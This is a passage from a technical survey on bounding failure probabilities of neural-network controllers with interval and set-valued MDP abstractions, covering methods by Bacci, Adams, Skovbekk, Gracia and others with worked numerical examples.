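Bacci and Parker turned to randomised policies in 2022. Their networks have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and end in a softmax function. Besides the pendulum, they used a ball that a paddle must keep bouncing and a car that must not run into the car ahead. The program builds the interval MDP as follows:

1. Take a region that has not been explored yet. Leave it alone if it touches the failure set or if the horizon has been reached.
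2. Split it until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount $\varphi$, the spread threshold, within any part.
3. For every part $q_c$ and action $a$, compute the successor region. For each direction $\delta$ of the template, its limit is $h_\delta = \max_{s \in q_c} \langle \delta, E(s,a) \rangle$.
4. Add the new region to the model or, if merging is on, merge it into an earlier region that contains it.

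The successor calculation in step 3 comes from *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021), which used it to prove that a neural controller keeps a deterministic system safe forever. The proof is complete once every new region lies inside earlier ones, because the system can then never leave the regions already checked.

Merging can close a probabilistic model in the same way, but a finite horizon remains useful because a small failure probability at every step adds up over a long run.

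### What shape, spread threshold and merging contribute

The results of the 2022 study depend heavily on the settings:

| Benchmark | Steps | Shape | Spread threshold | Merging | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | no | 0.006 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes or no | 0 |
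| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 |
| Cruise control | 7 | boxes | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | yes or no | 0.057 |

Within each benchmark, every row uses the same policy and start states, so the differences come entirely from the abstraction. For cruise control, the coarsest setting gives an upper bound of 62 percent on the crash probability, twenty times the best bound.

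The two cruise-control rows with merged boxes differ only in the spread threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the adversary can shift up to half of the probability towards a bad action at every step. Suppose a crash takes three wrong actions in a row, and each time the car is in a part where the probability of the wrong action ranges from almost zero up to the threshold. The upper bound on the crash probability is then $0.5^3 = 0.125$ for a threshold of 0.5, 0.036 for 0.33 and 0.001 for 0.1. If the car is actually in the corner of each part where the wrong action has probability 0.01, the true crash probability is $0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$.

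A lower threshold requires more parts. If the probability of an action rises from 0 to 1 across a region, the region must be split into at least two parts for a threshold of 0.5, four for 0.33 and ten for 0.1. With two actions, two parts give four successors, and splitting this way at every step would produce about 16,000 regions at the seventh step. Ten parts give 20 successors, which would produce 1.28 billion. Actual models are far smaller because most regions do not cross such a transition, but Bacci found in a test example that the number of regions rises exponentially as the threshold falls.

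How much precision merging loses depends on the shape of the regions. The height and speed of a bouncing ball are linked, because a ball that has fallen further is also faster. The reachable states therefore form a slanted band, and a box around this band also contains states in which the ball is both low and slow, from which it may stop bouncing. Once a large box is in the model, merging replaces the many later regions that lie inside it with the box itself, so the calculation then allows the ball to be anywhere in the box. An octagon cuts off the low, slow corner, which explains why merging loosened the bound with boxes but not with octagons.

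The bound of 0 for the bouncing ball shows how much precision a better shape, here the octagon, can add, but it may be weak evidence of the trained network's quality. A softmax policy leaves every sequence of actions possible. If the bound is exactly 0, then no sequence of hits and misses can stop the ball within 20 steps, and an untrained network would be just as safe. Otherwise, the bound is positive but too small to appear in the table. The zero bounds from MOSAIC do not have this problem, because those networks are deterministic and the guarantee depends on the action they pick.

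According to Bacci, the pendulum policy gives all three actions about the same probability near the upright position, where the pole starts and the direction of the next push hardly matters. The probabilities vary little there, so few splits are necessary. When the pole leans or moves faster, some actions become more likely than others, and in one part of the state space the policy pushes the pole downwards to swing it round and catch it on the other side. The upper bound of 0.057 has no matching lower bound, so it is unclear how much of it is real risk and how much is due to the abstraction. Simulating the policy from many start states would give a rough answer.

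### Training the policy on regions from the start

Most of the effort in the 2022 construction goes into handling a network whose output changes from point to point. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, avoid this by dividing the state space into a grid before training and feeding the network the limits of the current cell instead of the exact state. The network's output is therefore constant on each cell. In one of their examples, a car in a valley has position 0.19 and speed 0.01. The network receives the intervals $[0, 0.2]$ and $[0, 0.02]$, as it would for any other state in that cell.

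The change requires only twice as many network inputs and a small function between the system and the network that looks up the cell. The learning algorithm stays the same, and Jin and colleagues added the function to three common algorithms. The analyst runs the network once to find out what the policy does in a cell. For a network of the pendulum's size, this takes about 4,500 multiplications, whereas the 2022 approach solves six mixed-integer programs for one part. The analyst does not need to know the weights or the type of activation function.

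Jin and colleagues studied deterministic policies and deterministic systems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, extended the idea to randomised policies. They call the cells decision units. The action probabilities are exact on each unit, so the finite model is an ordinary MDP, as it was for faulty actuators. They also reuse abstract states based on the units, so the model grows more slowly than an unfolding would.

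The motion of the system still causes a loss of precision, as it does with any fixed partition. In the valley example, the states that follow from one cell lie in the box $[0.11, 0.39] \times [0.015, 0.025]$, which overlaps four cells. A model whose states are whole cells must allow a move to any of them. This loss can accumulate over time. If a point moves 0.1 units to the right at each step and the cells are one unit wide, the box that follows from $[0, 1]$ is $[0.1, 1.1]$, which reaches into the next cell. The model therefore allows the point to advance by a whole cell at every step. After ten steps, the point can be ten cells away in the model, although it has actually moved by the width of one cell.

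Smaller cells reduce this error and improve the policy, since the network can respond to finer differences, but verification then takes more computation. Jin and colleagues tune the cell size during training. On four standard control tasks, their policies performed about as well as policies trained in the usual way.

Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the 2022 method, with less computation. However, both the policy and the method differ in this comparison. A policy trained on decision units is a different function from one trained on exact states and may have a different true failure probability, so a smaller upper bound can reflect a safer policy, a more precise analysis or both.

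More fundamentally, the approach cannot verify an existing network. Someone who receives a trained controller from a supplier, or who needs a policy that reacts to exact states, still has to bound the network's output over regions. A partial workaround is to put the lookup function in front of the finished network, so that the network receives the centre of the current cell instead of the exact state. The combined controller is constant on each cell and easy to analyse. But the guarantee covers only the combined controller, which must therefore be the one deployed, and it may perform worse than the original because the network was not trained on rounded inputs.

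The objection is weaker for a developer who controls the training. The developer wants a policy that is good and provably safe, and gives up little if the policy from abstract training performs as well as the alternative.

### Horizons and network sizes since 2020

The networks in the 2022 study were no larger than those in MOSAIC. The horizon for a given network went from 7 steps to between 6 and 20, but the benchmarks and sources of randomness differed. Abstract training allows longer horizons, but only for policies trained that way.

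Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the limit on the horizon for a different kind of system, in which the state variables are bounded integers. Examples include planning problems where a network stacks blocks, slides the tiles of a puzzle or loads packages onto a truck. The network picks its action deterministically, and the action has a few possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. For example, a block may fall onto the table, and the policy fails if too many blocks end up there.

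This method groups two states into the same abstract state if they satisfy exactly the same linear conditions on the variables, such as $x + y \le 1$. The list of conditions starts with the one that defines failure, and the program adds more where the abstraction is too coarse. The program computes an upper bound on the probability of failure from the abstraction. For a lower bound, it looks for real runs of the policy that start in the same state and end in failure, and adds up their probabilities.

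Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The analysis finished on 16 of 32 problems. In ten of these, it showed that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95 in the worst case. In the other six, the lower and upper bounds on this probability were at most 0.04 apart and lay between 0.17 and 0.41. For all four truck problems, the upper bound was still 1 when the program ran out of time or memory.

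Running times rose steeply with the size of the network. On one four-block problem, the analysis took 18 seconds with 16 units per layer, 33 seconds with 32 and 7,553 seconds with 64. The policies were trained separately and have different failure probabilities, so size may not be the only reason. General-purpose model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five of them, and only Storm solved any problem. It solved one, in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 for the new method.

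These results do not carry over directly to the pendulum or to cruise control, whose variables are continuous. The proof that the program always terminates requires finitely many concrete states, because in the worst case the program can keep adding conditions until every state is separate. Vinzent and colleagues name continuous variables as an important direction for future work.

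## Neural controllers in systems with continuous noise

The pendulum network chooses among three actions, so an analyst can follow each action separately. Many controllers output a number instead, such as a motor force or a steering angle, and many systems receive a disturbance that can take any value. A common model of such a system is

$$x' = f(x, u(x)) + w,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the function that the neural network computes, $f$ describes the physics, and $w$ is random noise, drawn independently at every step. Gaussian noise can carry the system to any state at all. The analyst therefore divides the state space into fixed cells and bounds the probability of moving between each pair of cells.

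Write $T(q' \mid x)$ for the probability that the next state lies in cell $q'$ when the present state is $x$. This probability varies within the source cell $q$, so the transition interval runs from its minimum to its maximum:

$$\underline{P}(q,q') = \min_{x \in q} T(q' \mid x), \qquad \overline{P}(q,q') = \max_{x \in q} T(q' \mid x).$$

With a fixed controller, there are no actions to choose, so these intervals define an interval Markov chain. Wider intervals are also sound, which helps because the exact ones can take a lot of computation. Finding them generally requires numerical searches over the state space, as *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) points out. The calculation is much faster when the noise is Gaussian and the cells are boxes.

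### Gaussian noise and box-shaped cells

Let $m = f(x, u(x))$ be the state that the system would reach without noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the next state follows a bell curve with mean $m$. For a system with one variable, the probability of landing in a target cell $[a,b]$ is

$$g(m) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b-m}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

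where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The function $g$ peaks when $m$ is at the centre of the target and falls as $m$ moves away on either side. The analyst therefore needs only the set of possible means. The mean closest to the target's centre gives the upper end of the interval, and the mean farthest from it gives the lower end.

Take the system $x' = 0.5x + u + w$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, and let $[0,1]$ be both the source and the target cell. Suppose we know only that the network's output over this cell lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The term $0.5x$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so the mean lies in $[-0.2, 0.7]$. This range contains the target's centre, 0.5, where $g = \Phi(1) - \Phi(-1) = 0.683$. The possible mean farthest from the centre is −0.2, where $g = \Phi(2.4) - \Phi(0.4) = 0.336$. The transition interval is therefore $[0.336, 0.683]$.

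Now suppose a linear relaxation of the network shows that $u = 0.2 - 0.4x$ on this cell. The output still ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, but the mean is $0.2 + 0.1x$, which lies in $[0.2, 0.3]$. The interval shrinks to $[0.601, 0.645]$. The first calculation gave a wider interval because it paired every state with every output, ignoring that the controller pushes left when the state is far to the right.

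The difference grows over several steps. If leaving the cell counts as failure, the probability of surviving three steps is between 0.04 and 0.32 under the first interval and between 0.22 and 0.27 under the second.

A real network is seldom exactly linear on a cell, so a relaxation usually gives a band around a line. If $u$ lies within 0.05 of the line $0.2 - 0.4x$, the mean lies in $[0.15, 0.35]$ and the interval is $[0.573, 0.661]$, which is still far tighter than the first interval. The analyst should therefore bound the network and the physics together. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that connecting a network verifier to a separate reachability tool can produce reachable sets that are much too large. Bounding $f(x, u(x))$ as a single function, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this.

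The size of the noise determines how fine the cells must be. If the possible means span a range of width $\Delta$, the lower and upper probabilities differ by at most about $0.4\,\Delta/\sigma$. Suppose the mean lies between 0.95 and 1.05, at the edge of the target. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the probability of landing in the target is between 0.44 and 0.51. With $\sigma = 0.05$, it is between 0.16 and 0.84. A system with little noise therefore needs smaller cells near such edges, even though it may be safer.

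Some neural controllers sample the force from a distribution whose mean the network computes. If the force adds directly to the state, as in the example, the formula still applies. A force with standard deviation 0.3 and independent noise with standard deviation 0.5 combine into Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.58$.

### Several variables

If the noise acts independently on each variable, the probability of landing in a box is a product with one factor per variable. To bound this probability, Adams and colleagues enclose the possible means in another box and choose the closest and farthest mean for each variable separately. They then only have to evaluate a formula for each pair of cells. If the noise on different variables is correlated, they first rotate and rescale the coordinates to make it independent, so the cells must be boxes in the new coordinates.

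A box of means can contain points that are not possible means of the system. Suppose there are two variables, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the possible means form the line segment from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The midpoint of the segment gives the highest probability of landing in the square $[1,2] \times [1,2]$, which is 0.025. But the smallest box around the segment also contains the point $(1,1)$, which would give a probability of 0.228.

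Adams and colleagues also describe a tighter calculation. A linear relaxation gives lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the mean. Evaluating these bounds at one corner of the source cell produces a small box, and the convex hull of the boxes from all corners contains every possible mean. In the example, this hull can be the line itself. The lowest landing probability occurs at a corner of the hull, so the analyst only has to check the corners. Finding the highest requires convex optimisation, which is reliable but slow when there are millions of pairs. In their experiments, they used the hull only for lower bounds on moves to cells that overlap it, and boxes for everything else.

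### Noise that is not Gaussian

Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, give bounds that work for almost any noise distribution. They divide the set of possible noise values into pieces $c$, each with a known probability $\Pr(c)$. Let $\text{Reach}(q,c)$ be the set of next states that can follow when the state is in $q$ and the noise is in $c$. Then, for every $x$ in $q$,

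$$\sum_{c \,:\, \text{Reach}(q,c) \subseteq q'} \Pr(c) \;\le\; T(q' \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_{c \,:\, \text{Reach}(q,c) \cap q' \neq \emptyset} \Pr(c).$$

The lower bound adds up the pieces whose reachable set lies inside the target, because such noise leads into the target from every state in the source cell. The upper bound adds up the pieces whose reachable set touches the target, because all other noise misses it from every state. (The theorem as printed in 2023 has $= \emptyset$ in the upper bound. This is a misprint, since its proof uses $\neq \emptyset$, as do Gracia and Lahijanian when they restate the result.)

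An over-approximation of the reachable set is enough for both bounds, because if the over-approximation lies entirely inside or entirely outside the target, so does the true set. A network verifier can therefore supply the sets.

The bounds on the transition probability depend on how the analyst cuts the noise into pieces. For the controller $u = 0.2 - 0.4x$, the mean lies in $[0.2, 0.3]$. If the cuts are at multiples of 0.5, only the piece $[0, 0.5]$ leads to a set inside the target $[0,1]$, namely $[0.2, 0.8]$. The pieces $[-0.5, 0]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ lead to sets that partly overlap the target. The resulting interval is $[0.341, 0.819]$.

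Skovbekk and colleagues work out the best cuts for several kinds of noise. If the noise is added to a mean between $C$ and $D$ and the target is $[A,B]$, the lower bound is the probability that the noise lies between $A - C$ and $B - D$, and the upper bound is the probability that it lies between $A - D$ and $B - C$. Each bound needs only three pieces per variable, and the pieces can differ for every pair of cells. The table compares these bounds with the Gaussian formula for the same example.

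| What is known about the controller | Gaussian formula | Best noise pieces |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ lies in $[-0.2, 0.2]$ | [0.336, 0.683] | [0.070, 0.911] |
| $u = 0.2 - 0.4x$ | [0.601, 0.645] | [0.575, 0.671] |

Noise pieces give wider intervals than the Gaussian formula because each piece must be checked against the whole source cell at once. The Gaussian formula's lower bound is the probability of reaching the target from the least favourable state, whereas the lower bound from noise pieces counts only noise that leads to the target from every state in the cell. If the possible means span a wider range than the target, no noise value does this, and the lower bound is 0. A tight bound on the network therefore matters even more with noise pieces than with the Gaussian formula.

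In return, the method covers systems that the Gaussian formula cannot. The noise may multiply the state instead of adding to it, and its distribution may be skewed or have several peaks. Noise may also enter through a sensor, so that the network computes $u(x + v)$ from a disturbed reading. Even if $v$ is Gaussian, the network changes the shape of its distribution. With noise pieces, the analyst can treat $v$ as an extra input and use the verifier to bound the next state over a box of values for $x$ and $v$.

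Skovbekk and colleagues tested the method on systems without neural controllers. On a linear system with truncated Gaussian noise, their guaranteed probabilities differed from those of a specialised method by 0.0008 on average and by at most 0.02. The computation took about 90 seconds for this system and 4.5 hours for a nonlinear oscillator over a horizon of ten steps.

If the noise is a mixture of Gaussians with fixed weights, the analyst can also apply the Gaussian formula to each component and add up the weighted bounds. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, build models for such mixtures and note that mixtures can approximate any distribution as closely as desired. To guarantee a result for the original distribution, the analyst would still need to bound the approximation error.

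### Linear systems with ReLU controllers

Sun and colleagues studied a robot with linear dynamics, $x' = Ax + Bu + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise. A fixed ReLU network steers the robot using laser scanner distances. Their method computes only the upper ends of the transition intervals. This is enough for an upper bound on the failure probability, because the lower ends can all be set to 0.

Given a source cell, a target cell and a trial probability $r$, a solver searches for a state in the source cell from which the robot lands in the target cell with probability $r$ or more. The solver encodes the network exactly, including the phase of every ReLU unit. If no such state exists, $r$ is a valid upper bound on the transition probability. A binary search then approximates the smallest valid bound, taking seven solver runs per pair of cells for an accuracy of 0.01. The encoding requires the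 laser readings to be linear functions of position within each cell. This holds if each beam hits the same wall from everywhere in the cell.

The solver uses a simplified test for the landing probability. A convex polygon is the area on the inner side of several lines, so the probability of landing in it is at most the probability of landing on the inner side of any one line. The test only requires each of these probabilities to be at least $r$. It works for any convex cell, but it loses precision. In the earlier example with $u = 0.2 - 0.4x$, it gives an upper bound of 0.726 instead of 0.645. For a unit square with the mean at its centre and noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both directions, the bound is 0.841, while the true probability is 0.466.

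These upper bounds often sum to far more than one, so Sun and colleagues set every lower bound to 0 and use the sorting method of robust value iteration to limit the total to one.

They also merge distant cells to remove combinations of transition probabilities that no single state can produce. Suppose the network steers left around an obstacle from one half of a source cell and right from the other half. The cells on either side of the obstacle may then each have an upper bound of 0.8, although no single state makes both likely. If no possible mean gives both cells a landing probability of at least $p$, the probability of landing in either is at most the larger upper bound plus $p$ (or $2p$, if that is greater). With $p = 0.05$, the combined bound in this example is 0.85.

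Suppose the failure probability is 0.5 from the left cell, 0.4 from the right cell and 0 from all others. Without merging, the bound is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. The merged cell takes the larger failure probability, 0.5, so the bound becomes $0.85 \times 0.5 = 0.425$.

Merging does not always help. If the failure probability from the right cell is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the bound is 0.42 without merging, slightly better than 0.425 with it. The published rule would still merge the cells, because it compares the merged term with the sum before the total is limited to one. Both bounds are sound, so an implementation can compute both and keep the smaller.

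The solver also guides refinement. When it finds a state that nearly attains the upper bound for some target, Sun and colleagues draw a line from this state to the mean of its next state. They cut the source cell perpendicular to this line and shift the cut so that all states with high probabilities of landing in the target lie on one side. That side keeps the old bound, and the other gets a lower one.

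Sun and colleagues tested the method on a point-shaped robot in a two-dimensional room with obstacles. The network had three hidden layers with 32 units in total. For horizons of 3, 6 and 9 steps, the failure bounds were tighter than those from the interval-chain method that Lahijanian and colleagues published in 2015. Both methods used the same coarse partition, which puts the older method at a disadvantage because it relies on fine cells. Sun and colleagues give no running times, so it is unclear which method gives the better bound for the same amount of computation.

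They also simulated about 10,000 runs from one cell. Every computed bound was above the observed failure rate, and combining merging with refinement gave the closest bound. The gap grew with the horizon.

The formal definition counts a run as failed only if the robot is in an obstacle at the final step. To count earlier collisions too, the calculation must keep the value of every failed cell at 1 in each round, as robust value iteration does.

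### A network as the model of the physics

Adams and colleagues model the system's dynamics under each action $a$ with a trained network $f_a$, so the next state is $x' = f_a(x) + w$, where $w$ is Gaussian noise. An action can itself be a feedback controller, for example one that steers a car towards a given heading. They look for a switching strategy, which selects an action at every step to maximize the probability that the system completes a task.

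Linear relaxations of the networks give the possible means, and the calculation described above turns these into transition intervals for every pair of cells and every action. Robust value iteration then finds the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of success. In operation, the controller applies the action stored for the system's current cell and its progress on the task. Adams and colleagues prove that the true success probability under this strategy lies between the lower and upper values computed for the start cell. The proof is about the system that the networks describe, so applying it to a physical car also requires a bound on the networks' error.

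They began each experiment with a coarse grid and refined it step by step:

| System | Variables | Actions | Network for each action | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 units | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car passing an obstacle | 3 | 7 | 4 hidden layers of 50 units | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Larger test system | 5 | 3 | 5 hidden layers of 100 units | 15,000 | 2 hours |

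The car had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal area with a probability of at least 0.95. Refinement concentrated the small cells around the corners of the obstacle. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed about five times as many. In the five-variable system, the method showed that, for a large part of the state space, the strategy either almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

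### Checking a controller and designing one

The abstraction procedure is the same with and without control inputs, as Samari and colleagues note for finite models in general. But verification determines how well a given controller performs, while synthesis finds the best controller and the success probability it can guarantee.

Suppose that, from one cell, the system reaches its goal with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if it goes left, and between 0.5 and 0.6 if it goes right. Synthesis selects left and guarantees at least 0.7. That guarantee does not apply to an existing network that goes right, whose success probability is at most 0.6. If the network goes left from some states in the cell and right from others, the interval for the whole cell must cover $[0.5, 0.9]$. Verifying a fixed neural controller therefore requires bounds on its output in every cell, whereas a synthesised strategy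 applies one known action throughout each cell.

A synthesis model can still limit how well an existing network could perform. Maximising the probability of success over both the strategy and the adversary gives an upper bound for every controller that uses the same actions, even one that reacts to the exact state. In the example, no such controller can succeed with probability above 0.9. If the bound is below the required probability, retraining the network cannot meet the requirement, and the designer has to change the actions or the physical system.

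Refinement also affects the two tasks differently. For a fixed controller, a start cell that the analysis has certified or proved unsafe keeps that verdict. In synthesis, both bounds refer to the strategy found so far. A finer grid can lead to a better strategy, so the verdict for a start cell can reverse. Adams and colleagues saw cells move from "below 0.95" to "at least 0.95" for this reason.

The method can also check a fixed controller by treating it as the only action. If the physics model and the controller are both neural networks, the analyst can join them into one network and bound the combined network.

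### Size and precision in recent work

Published interval models of fixed neural controllers are still small. The robot that Sun and colleagues studied has two state variables, as does the car in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). That paper builds an interval MDP around a trained network that estimates the car's position from images, and the intervals represent errors in the estimate.

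Mathiesen and colleagues ran experiments on systems with more variables. They store a separate set of intervals for each variable instead of one interval for each pair of cells, as the next section explains. Their neural example is a pole on a cart, with a neural network modeling the physics and two control inputs to choose from. Their largest examples are linear systems without control inputs, so they are pure verification problems. In all three cases below, the task is to stay safe for ten steps.

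| System | Variables | Cells | Guaranteed probability, average over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model of a pole on a cart | 4 | 192,000 | 0.004 |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 0.958 |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 0.952 |

The linear systems needed only eight intervals per variable, while the neural model had about 21 and still produced almost no guarantee on average, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. For a linear system, the analyst can compute the exact range of each coordinate of the mean, whereas relaxing a network adds error in every cell. The pole is also hard to keep upright, so the low guarantee may partly reflect real failures. The average upper bound was about 0.77, so the bounds barely constrain the true probability.

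On the same neural model, the method of Adams and colleagues gave an average guarantee of 0.000 and took almost 12 hours to build the abstraction, compared with four minutes for the newer method. The newer method improved the guarantee by up to 0.41 in individual cells, so the averages understate its benefit in some cells. The linear system with seven variables took about four hours and 2.3 gigabytes of memory, whereas an ordinary interval model of it would have needed about 70 terabytes.

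A fixed neural policy can also be verified without a finite model. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a second network to assign a positive number to every state. The number is at most 1 at the start and very large in unsafe states, and it decreases on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. If the number is at least one million in all unsafe states, the probability of entering an unsafe state is at most one in a million. A verifier then checks that the trained network has these properties.

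Such a certificate must rise steeply between the start and the unsafe states, which makes it hard to verify. Badings and colleagues reduce this problem by working with logarithms, so that a rise from 1 to one million becomes a rise from 0 to 13.8. They verified that neural policies reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, for probability thresholds as high as 99.9999 percent. A coarse grid's transition intervals would rarely be tight enough for such a threshold.

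Failing to find a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. Mathiesen and colleagues observe that certificates also tend to give looser bounds than abstractions. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, 2026) develops both approaches and tests certificates on models of a four-rotor drone with six and eight variables. Mathiesen concludes that further progress depends on algorithms that exploit the structure of each system.

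## Where precision is lost, and models that lose less

For the neural cart-pole model, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe differed by about 0.76 on average. Five losses of precision can contribute to such a gap. The network bounds may be loose, the calculation may ignore that the action depends on the state, and the box around the possible next states may also include impossible ones. The interval MDP adds two more losses, because it treats each transition probability separately and lets the adversary choose a new point in the region at every step.

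### Loose network bounds and lost dependence

Suppose a network picks a dangerous action with probability 0.01 in every state of a region, and that action always causes failure. If the system otherwise stays in the region, it fails within 20 steps with probability $1 - 0.99^{20} = 0.18$. If a loose relaxation puts the upper limit on the action's probability at 0.03, the upper bound on failure rises to 0.46. The softmax limits of 0.27 and 0.73 for an action whose probability is always 0.5 are loose in the same way.

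Errors in probabilities at most add up from step to step, as they do when the environment model is wrong. Errors in the set of next states can grow much faster, because the next step starts from the enlarged set.

In the system $x' = x + u$, the controller $u = -0.5x$ halves the distance to zero at every step. From $[-1, 1]$, the true next states fill $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If the analyst keeps only the range of $u$, $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and ignores its dependence on $x$, the computed set is $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After seven steps, the true set is 128 times narrower than at the start, and the computed one is about 17 times wider. Ignoring this dependence also made a transition interval in the earlier Gaussian example eight times wider. Bounding the network and the physics as one function removes most of this loss.

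### Boxes around a turning set

When a unit square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of length $\sqrt{2}$. If each later step turns the previous box by 45 degrees and encloses it in a new one, the sides grow by another factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each time. After seven steps, the side length is $\sqrt{2}^{\,7} \approx 11.3$ and the box has 128 times the area of the true set, which is still a unit square. Oscillating systems also rotate their states. With suitable units, the angle and speed of a gently swinging pendulum trace a circle.

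Octagons remove the loss in this example because their slanted sides match the turned square exactly, but they do less well at other angles. After seven turns of 22.5 degrees, the box is 6.5 times as wide as the original and the octagon is 2.1 times as wide, while the true set fits in a box only 1.3 times as wide.

On a fixed grid, the calculation returns to whole cells after every step, so the excess cannot multiply in this way. For a pure rotation, the excess grows by a few cell widths per step. But each step still encloses the possible means in a box. In an example from Mathiesen, a square cell with sides of 0.1 maps to a slanted parallelogram with area 0.007, and the box around it has area 0.01.

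### A new point at every step

An abstraction can also lose precision even when every transition interval is exact. Let the position $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the system fail at each step with probability $0.2x$. If it survives, it moves to $1 - x$, so the higher the risk at one step, the lower it is at the next. The highest failure probability is 0.2 over two steps and $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$ over ten.

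With a single region $[0, 1]$, the interval for failure is $[0, 0.2]$, which is exactly the range of the true probabilities. But the adversary can pick $x = 1$ at every step, because the finite model does not record that the system has just left the dangerous end. The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ over two steps and 0.89 over ten.

Splitting the region in half lowers the two-step bound to $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$, and splitting it into four equal parts lowers the bound to 0.24. Using a committed adversary does not solve the problem, because its bound can be too low.

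### Intervals that ignore each other

Gracia and Lahijanian use a system with uniform noise to isolate the precision lost by bounding each transition probability with a separate interval. They divide the noise into five pieces, each with probability 1/5, and consider the transitions from one cell. Depending on the exact state and noise value, the first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6.

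No noise piece is certain to end in any particular cell, so every lower bound is zero. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6, which can each be reached by only one piece, and 2/5 for the four cells between them. These intervals allow the adversary to assign probability 1/5 to cell 1, 2/5 to each of cells 2 and 3, and zero to the rest. The real system cannot do this because the fifth noise piece always ends in cell 5 or 6, which gives those two cells a combined probability of at least 1/5.

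The intervals do not specify the sum of the transition probabilities to the two cells. Partitioning the noise more finely helps if some of the smaller reachable sets then fit inside one cell, but others will still cross a cell boundary.

### Bounds on groups of cells

A multi-interval MDP adds limits on the total probability of chosen groups of cells. For every group $G$ on the list, the adversary's distribution $p$ must satisfy

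$$\underline{P}(q,c,G) \;\le\; \sum_{q' \in G} p(q') \;\le\; \overline{P}(q,c,G).$$

The noise-partitioning formula gives these limits, with the whole group as the target. If every group is a single cell, the model is an ordinary interval MDP. A two-layer model uses single cells and a second, coarser division into non-overlapping groups.

In the example, a coarse layer with the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} forces a probability of at least 1/5 into cells 5 and 6. But the adversary can put 2/5 on each of cells 2 and 3 and 1/5 on cell 6. This leaves nothing for cells 4 and 5, although the fourth noise piece always ends in one of them. Overlapping groups fix this. Gracia and Lahijanian suggest one group for each noise piece, containing the cells that its reachable set touches. Here, that adds the groups {2, 3} and {4, 5}.

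Even then, the model allows some impossible distributions. The adversary can put 1/5 on cell 5 and nothing on cells 4 and 6, which satisfies the limits for both {4, 5} and {5, 6}. The fourth and fifth noise pieces would then have a combined probability of 1/5 instead of 2/5. A limit on {4, 5, 6} would rule this out, but six cells already have 63 possible groups, and each additional cell roughly doubles that number.

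### A fixed probability for each group

A set-valued MDP does not require choosing groups. It stores the exact probability $\Pr(n)$ of each noise piece $n$ and the set $G_n$ of cells that the piece can lead to. The noise piece is drawn at random, and the adversary then selects a cell in $G_n$. Gracia and Lahijanian adapted this model from research on planning.

The model is sound because, from any state in the source cell, noise in piece $n$ leads to some cell in $G_n$. The true distribution therefore spreads each piece's probability over its own group, which the adversary may also do. To make failure as likely as possible, the adversary sends each piece entirely to the worst cell in its group:

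$$\max_{p} \sum_{q'} p(q')\, V_{k-1}(q') \;=\; \sum_{n} \Pr(n)\, \max_{q' \in G_n} V_{k-1}(q').$$

This requires searching each group, but not sorting or solving a linear program. The model resembles an unfolding, in which each action has its own successor region, but here the successors are existing cells.

The table gives the one-step failure bound for the five-piece example under two assumptions about which cells fail. The multi-interval model uses single cells and one group per noise piece.

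| Cells that fail | Interval | Two-layer | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first row, only three noise pieces can lead to a failing cell, so the failure probability is at most 0.6. In the second row, four pieces can lead to one.

### The ordering and its premises

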